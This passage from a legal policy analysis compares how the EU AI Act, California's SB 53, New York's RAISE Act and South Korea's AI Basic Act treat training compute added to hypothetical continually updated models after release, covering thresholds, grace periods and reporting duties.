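The stolen weights are the hardest case. A strict reading would exclude the theft, because it happened and was discovered before the crossing. But it still matters to every later judgement about M's risks. An honest assessment would have to include it, so the provider gains little by leaving the AI Office to find it there. Reporting the theft in October does not make the provider liable for failing to report it in June.

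### Customers who built on an older version

When M crosses the threshold, the model duties remain with M's provider. A company that sells a product based on the March version does not become the provider of a systemic-risk model. Customers who build on M have a right to up-to-date documentation, and the European Commission notes that they may file a reasoned complaint with the AI Office if they think M's provider has broken the rules.

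For a company that modified the weights, the outcome can depend on whether it did so before or after the crossing. Suppose it fine-tuned the March version in May with 5 × 10^22 FLOP and could not know or estimate M's training compute. M was then below the threshold, so the substitute limit was 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP and the company became the provider of a modified general-purpose model. The limit for the same work in November is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so a company that does it then does not become a provider.

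M's crossing should not move the May company's model into the systemic-risk class. The Commission presumes that a modified model has high-impact capabilities if the modifier becomes its provider by changing a model that "has been classified" as posing systemic risk. Nobody could have classified M that way in May, and the modification is finished. But the guidelines give the May company no way to drop its ordinary provider duties in October, even though an identical modification made then would not create them. The company could reasonably ask the AI Office to treat it like one that makes the same modification in October.

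Crossing can also affect customers indirectly, through the provider's decision to retire old versions. Suppose a customer sells a tool that screens job applications, a high-risk use under the Act, and runs it on the March version. The rules for such systems start to apply on 2 December 2027. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* page shows, a system already on the market by then is generally covered only if its design later changes significantly. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.)

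If M's provider withdraws the March version in January 2028 to save the cost of assessing it, the customer has to move to newer weights. If that counts as a significant design change, the tool would lose its exemption and need a conformity assessment, and the customer would have new duties because of the provider's decision. A provider that expects to retire a version should give long notice, and a customer that depends on one should ask for this in its contract.

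### How product law treats systems that learn

In EU product law, later changes to a product can lead to a new assessment. The European Commission's Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product rules, says a product may count as new after important changes meant to alter its "original performance, purpose or type". The Commission quotes this passage in the guidelines to explain why only some modifications by outside companies create a new provider, but does not use it to divide a provider's own model into old and new models.

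The AI Act (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2024) has a more precise concept for high-risk systems, called substantial modification. This is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose for which the provider had it assessed. A substantially modified system needs a new assessment, even if its current user simply continues to use it.

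Article 43(4) exempts changes to a learning system that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. The European Union replaced another paragraph of Article 43 in July 2026 but did not change this one.

If M were a high-risk system under these rules, its provider would have had to define the permitted changes before 1 March. For instance, it might have allowed updates that improve accuracy on existing tasks but not updates that add new functions. The first assessment would cover every update within those limits, but an update that went beyond them and affected compliance would need a new assessment. An unmodified March copy would keep its status in either case.

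M's position is almost the reverse. Nobody assesses it for systemic risk before release, the provider sets no limits on later changes, and then one event in October brings every version still in use under the stricter rules. New duties apply even to a copy whose weights have not changed since March, because other copies were changed.

A manufacturer usually loses control of a machine when it sells it, so it would be unfair to impose new duties on last year's machines whenever the manufacturer releases a new design. By contrast, M's provider runs the March version on its own servers and can test, restrict or withdraw it at any time. Weights that people have downloaded are much more like machines already sold. The duties for old versions should therefore be heaviest where the provider still has control and can do the most about the risks.

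### If M had come out in July 2025

The European Commission applies the 2027 deadline in Article 111(3) to models released before 2 August 2025 "throughout their entire lifecycle". If M had come out on 1 July 2025, this grace period would therefore have covered its crossing in February 2026.

Under the wording of Article 111(3), the provider would not yet have to carry out the systemic-risk duties. The article refers to "the obligations laid down in this Regulation", without separating the duties a model had at the start from those it acquires later. The delay also appears to cover the duty to notify. The European Commission expected some providers to notify it within two weeks after 2 August 2025, but only for systemic-risk models they planned to release after that date. It set no early notification date for older models.

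The provider should therefore notify the Commission by Monday 2 August 2027. The article requires it to have taken the necessary steps to comply by that date, so it should not expect the extra two weeks that other providers had in August 2025. It could notify earlier, which would give the AI Office time to discuss the first assessment.

The main argument against this reading is that the grace period exists to help providers adapt models they built before the rules applied. In July 2025, M was not a systemic-risk model, so its provider had no systemic-risk model to adapt. The provider chose to continue training into 2026, when it knew the rules. On this view, the crossing creates a new legal situation, and lawmakers had no reason to postpone the obligations that come with it.

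Article 111(2) makes it hard to argue that later training ends a general-purpose model's grace period. Under that paragraph, a high-risk system loses its exemption if its design changes significantly. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Union explains that the exemption covers further units of the same type and model only while the design remains unchanged. Article 111(3), which covers general-purpose models, contains no such condition. Lawmakers could have added one when they revised Article 111 in 2026. They changed the paragraph on high-risk systems and added a paragraph on marking AI-generated content, but artificialintelligenceact.eu shows no amendment to the paragraph on general-purpose models.

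The Commission's guidelines do not bind courts, so a court could still adopt the narrower reading. But the Commission could hardly fine a provider for following the guidelines.

By 2 August 2027, M would have reached 1.53 × 10^25 FLOP without its provider having any systemic-risk duties. A provider that trained faster could reach a much higher total by then. This gives providers of old models a strong reason to describe every large training run as an update. The most obvious limit is that a second large pre-training run might start a new lifecycle, but the guidelines are unclear on this.

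Before the Commission published its guidelines, it was unclear whether later modifications shared the original model's grace period. *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*, published by the law firm Simmons & Simmons in July 2025, argued that they should. The firm wrote that it would be "farcical" for a minor tweak to trigger duties when the whole original model had none. It also pointed out that a company could not properly document changes to a model's architecture if no regulatory documentation described the original.

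These arguments are good when the changes are small, but weaker when training nearly doubles a model's compute. Simmons & Simmons also wanted the grace period to cover modifications by outside companies, but the Commission's lifecycle includes only development by the provider or on its behalf. If an outside company modified the July 2025 version in 2026 using more than a third of that version's training compute, it would apparently be placing a new model on the market and have to comply immediately, while M's own provider could wait until 2027.

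### What changed from the April 2025 draft

In the draft's section "Transitional rules, grandfathering, and retroactive compliance", the AI Office repeated the 2027 deadline but did not say that it covered a model's entire lifecycle. This mattered because the draft also treated some updated models as distinct. If M had been released on 1 July 2025, its added training would have reached 3 × 10^24 FLOP on about 1 May 2026. The newer versions would then have become a distinct model for the systemic-risk duties and would not have qualified for the grace period. Under the final guidelines, the same versions have until August 2027 to comply.

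Both texts also limit what a provider has to correct retroactively. In the draft, the AI Office said providers did not have to retrain models "already trained before 2 August 2025", or make them unlearn material, where copyright measures could not be applied to past actions. It made similar allowances for training data information that was missing or would take disproportionate effort to retrieve. The phrase "already trained" is hard to apply to a continually trained model, because its training never clearly ends.

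The European Commission's final text ties the relief to the date of release instead. M's provider could therefore use the relief for a July 2025 release even though training continued afterwards. The provider would have to disclose and justify each gap in its copyright policy and its public summary of the training data. The relief does not excuse the provider from assessing M's systemic risks once the grace period ends.

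The draft guidelines separately invited providers of older systemic-risk models to discuss their difficulties. The final guidelines also replaced this invitation with a general promise of support for all older models, and removed the word "retroactive" from the heading.

M's actual provider released the model in March 2026, so it cannot use any of this relief. If it lost the records of where its pre-training data came from, it cannot rely on the allowance for older models, because the documentation rules already applied when it collected them. It can still ask the AI Office to take the practical difficulty into account, but has no comparable exception to cite.

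## How California, New York and South Korea treat compute added after release

California, New York and South Korea also use training compute to pick out the most advanced models, but their threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. Model M would need more than 25 years to get there. Suppose instead that a provider builds M10, a model with ten times M's compute throughout. It has one trillion parameters, stands at 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP at release on 1 March 2026 and gains 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP a month. M10 therefore passes 10^26 on about 11 October 2026, the day M passes 10^25. (In the EU, M10 would have crossed on the twelfth day of pre-training, and nobody would need to argue about its later updates.)

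### What California adds up

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a broadly trained model that people can adapt to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". *California's SB 53*, a guide by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, also treats the figure as cumulative. The definition does not mention deployment, so a provider cannot argue, as recital 111 allows in the EU, that compute added after deployment does not count.

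It could instead argue that only material modifications count and that each five-hour update is too small to be material, which would keep M10 at 7.8 × 10^25 forever. This argument is weak because the word "any" comes before fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and "other" implies that both are already examples of material modifications. The legislature also instructed courts to construe the law liberally, in line with its purposes.

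SB 53 has much less detail than the Commission's guidelines on which compute counts toward the total. It does not mention synthetic data, discarded samples or failed runs. But reinforcement learning can't happen without the attempts that the algorithm scores, so the compute for generating them should count. If M10 trains on its own attempts and none are discarded, it crosses the threshold in mid-August, as M did on the same assumption.

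Planned compute also counts, and it can make a company a frontier developer before its model passes 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is someone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the definition. If M10's provider approves a year of later training on 1 February 2026, it intends to use 1.14 × 10^26 operations and becomes a frontier developer that day. The words "intends to use" would have no effect if, as one could argue, no frontier model existed until the total passed 10^26.

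A frontier developer is a large frontier developer if its group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. M10's provider qualifies, assuming the same €2 billion turnover as M's provider earlier. It must publish a frontier AI framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. The law has no grace period, so on this reading the framework is due eight months before the crossing. From the time the company becomes a frontier developer, the law also protects staff who report dangers from any foundation model, including those below the threshold.

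"Intends" is narrower than the EU's "becomes known". A provider with no training plan may be able to forecast the crossing in August without having decided to pass the threshold, although a provider that keeps training at the same pace arguably intends that result.

### When California's report is due

A release triggers the main public duty. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The report must give the release date, languages, intended uses and any general restrictions. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

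M10's provider does not have to produce a report on 1 March, because at 7.8 × 10^25 operations M10 is not yet a frontier model, whatever its provider intends. The October update that takes M10 over the threshold is harder to classify. It can't be a modified version of an existing frontier model, because M10 was not one before. If it isn't a new frontier model either, M10 enters the class without any report. Treating the update as a new frontier model fits the purpose of the law much better, so the provider should have its report ready by 11 October. That date is clearer than the one the EU's Code of Practice gives for a model that crosses the threshold while in use.

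After that, the next report is due when the provider deploys a "substantially modified" version, a term that SB 53 does not define. Large frontier developers must explain in their frameworks how they decide that a model has been substantially modified. Smaller frontier developers don't need a framework, so they may never publish their criteria. Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation also apply only to large developers.

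SB 53's definition of "deploy" excludes access given to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate the model. That exclusion is unlikely to cover M10, because the service is open to the public and people use it to get answers, even though the provider also trains on their conversations.

Several other duties apply even without a release. Once M10 is a frontier model, its provider must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the provider must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law encourages but does not require reports about models below the threshold, so the provider doesn't have to report an incident that it discovers and resolves before October. A large developer must also send the office summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk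 from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

SB 53 has no express rule for older versions, but it describes developers applying later training to "a preceding foundation model". This wording suggests that the earlier weights remain a separate model with their own, smaller compute total. M10's March version would then stay outside the law even if customers could still choose it in November. The Commission does not share the similar view that each version should be judged by its own compute.

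### New York

New York's RAISE Act now defines a frontier model and a frontier developer as California's law does, including the wording on later fine-tuning and intended compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 but complained that it put broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

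The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to its official contents page, so M10's provider has no duties under it in December 2026. When the Act takes effect, M10's training compute will be 1.08 × 10^26 operations.

The amendments in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* require a transparency report when a provider deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, as California does. M10 crosses the threshold before the law takes effect, so New York requires no report from its provider until the provider next deploys such a model. This gap should do little harm, because the California report must have the same contents and be on the provider's website anyway.

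New York also requires a filing that California does not. From 1 January, no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The developer files it with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and renews it every two years, or earlier if the model changes owner or the information changes materially. A missing statement can cost $1,000 a day. The statement identifies only the company, its owners and its contacts. The developer need not report M10's compute or risks, and a provider that has already filed because of another frontier model would have nothing to add when M10 crosses the threshold.

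Because the duty applies to operating a model, it also covers versions that the provider released before 2027 and no longer changes. Suppose the provider keeps the version of 30 November 2026, trained with 1.05 × 10^26 operations, for customers who want fixed weights. New York does not require a transparency report for that version, but the provider still needs a disclosure statement to keep running it. The provider must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred.

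The New York office can make rules to implement the whole law, so it could define "substantially modified". California's Office of Emergency Services has a narrower power under SB 53 to accept federal incident-reporting standards in place of the state's own.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its Enforcement Decree took effect on 22 January 2026, and the Korean authorities are generally holding off fines and investigations for at least a year, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) gives the threshold as cumulative training compute of at least 10^26 FLOP. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* gives it in operations per second, which measures a computer's speed rather than the amount of training.

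Article 32 and the decree cover an AI that passes the compute threshold only if it also uses the most advanced technology and poses a risk of widespread, significant effects on life, physical safety and fundamental rights. BSA, a software industry group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, sets out these conditions in comments to the Korean government. The operator of such an AI must identify, assess and reduce risks over the AI's whole lifecycle, run a system for monitoring and handling safety incidents, and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT.

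South Korea's technology condition could exclude M10. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 used more than four times as much compute as M10's total when it crossed the threshold. In the EU, a provider has to argue for an exception on such grounds, whereas South Korea includes them in the test for whether a model is covered. This somewhat weakens the complaint that a cumulative count brings ageing models under regulation.

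The detail on counting is in a ministry notice that was still a draft on 24 August 2026. The draft counts all computation related to training, including data preprocessing and fine-tuning, but lets an operator exclude computation that did not substantially contribute to a real improvement in performance. BSA's *Comments on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026) objected that nobody had defined a substantial contribution, and urged the ministry to wait until it had finished a wider review of the Act.

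For a continually trained model, one of these two rules can bring the crossing date forward and the other can delay it. Suppose M10's provider uses a judge model to select training data from live answers, at ten times the scale described earlier for M. The judging takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP a month. If it counts as preprocessing, the compute counted for M10 each month triples, and M10 crosses the threshold in mid-May 2026. Now suppose there is no judge, and half of the later training only refreshes facts that M10 already knew. If the provider may leave that half out, M10 crosses in May 2027. No other law compared here lets a provider subtract training because it achieved little, and the provider would need experiments to show which updates achieved little.

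None of the three Korean conditions refers to planned compute. The duties begin when the AI meets all three, even without a new release. The draft doesn't specify whether Article 32 applies to models or to finished systems, and the treatment of older versions depends on this. If it applies to models, M10's March version has its own total and could stay below the threshold. If it applies to systems, the law might cover the whole of a chatbot that offers both the March and October versions.

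Under the draft, an outside operator that substantially modifies an AI and thereby brings it within Article 32 takes on every duty, including those that concern the original training. Suppose another company trains M10's release weights with a further 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, for a total of 1.02 × 10^26. BSA points out that this company would have all the duties despite knowing least about how M10 was developed, while the original developer, still below the threshold, would have none. BSA wants the modifier's duties to cover only the risks from the modification. The objection is fair, but the ministry would then have to accept that nobody is responsible for the risks in the original model.

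It is unclear whether the same company would be a frontier developer in California. The modified model passes the 10^26 threshold because the count includes the original training run. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to the compute that "the person has used", and this company has itself used less than a quarter of the threshold. Under the EU's one-third criterion, the company would not become a provider.

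### The US reporting proposal of 2024

On 11 September 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a draft rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), for companies that develop very large models or own very large computing clusters. Companies would have notified the bureau every quarter of models above 10^26 operations, including their plans for the next six months, according to Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. The bureau would then have sent questions, which companies would have had 30 days to answer, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes Reporting Requirements* (2024).

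If the rule had counted all of M10's training, and reports had been due at the end of each quarter, the report of 31 March 2026 would have covered expected training through the end of September, when M10 stands at 9.9 × 10^25. The report of 30 June would have included the threshold crossing, more than three months before it happened. Even a provider with no long-term plan would have had to forecast six months of training every quarter, which leaves less room to dispute when it knew the model would cross the threshold.

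The proposal was based mainly on President Biden's Executive Order 14110 and the Defense Production Act, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. Ansari lists that order as revoked, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) appears never to have issued a final rule.

### A compute total or the next release

| | California | New York, from 1 January 2027 | South Korea |
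|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Original run plus later training | Same as California | All training-related compute, less what did not help (draft) |
| Planned compute | Can make the company a frontier developer | Same as California | No trigger |
| What starts the duties | Developer status for the framework, the total for incident reports, a release for the transparency report | Same, plus a filing to develop, deploy or operate | The total and two further conditions |
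| Versions already in use | Probably judged by their own compute | Same, but running one above 10^26 requires the filing | Unclear |
| M10 | Framework from 1 February 2026 if the provider has approved a year of training, report by 11 October | Filing by 1 January 2027 | Risk duties from about 11 October 2026, if M10 meets the other conditions |

All three laws use a model's total training compute to decide whether they cover it, but they differ in what triggers duties after that. In South Korea, as in the EU, M10's provider can take on new duties when the model's total passes the threshold, even without a new launch. This approach suits models whose compute grows gradually, but only the provider can know when the total passes the threshold.

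A release is easier to see, because customers and journalists will notice if a company launches a model without publishing a report. The developer also chooses the release date, so it can finish its assessment first. If M10's provider held back its updates from 30 September to 1 December, as in the earlier example of an internal version, California's rule would set a single clear deadline of 1 December for the report. The summaries of risk from internal use would partly cover the weeks in between.

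Constant updates remove most of this advantage. M10's users receive new weights every five hours without an announcement, so outsiders can see neither a substantial modification nor a compute total. How often the provider reports then depends on the test it writes into its own framework.

| Possible test for "substantially modified" | Further reports on M10 in the year after 11 October 2026 |
|---|---|
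| Any change to the weights | About 1,750 |
| 10 percent more compute than the last reported version | Three, in January, May and September 2027 |
| A third more compute than the last reported version | One, in September 2027 |
| Launch under a new name | None, if the name stays the same |

The first test is absurd, and the last is too lenient because it would let M10 reach 1.36 × 10^26 operations with only one report, from the previous October. California can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, but would find it harder to penalise one for choosing an undemanding test. The state's main protection against this is publicity, since anyone can read the framework. The developer must review it every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

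Whatever the test, the provider has to compare each update with the version described in its last report. Otherwise, a series of small updates could add up to a large change without any of them meeting the test. A good framework would also include tests of dangerous skills and require an early report if the results changed.

Once a model like M10 is in the class, fixed reporting dates look better than either trigger. Total training compute would still determine when the model enters. After that, the provider would report every three or six months, and sooner after a sharp change. Some reports would contain little, but writing a short one takes less work than arguing over whether 400 small updates add up to a substantial one. California already uses a three-month default for risks from internal use, so extending it to models in constant public use would not be a large step.

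California could consider the problem soon, because its Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. The department has to consider whether developers can tell before training or deployment that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can check it. A model that passes 10^26 operations while in use raises difficulties on all three points. But the mandatory review covers only the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", so the department does not have to review the term "substantially modified".
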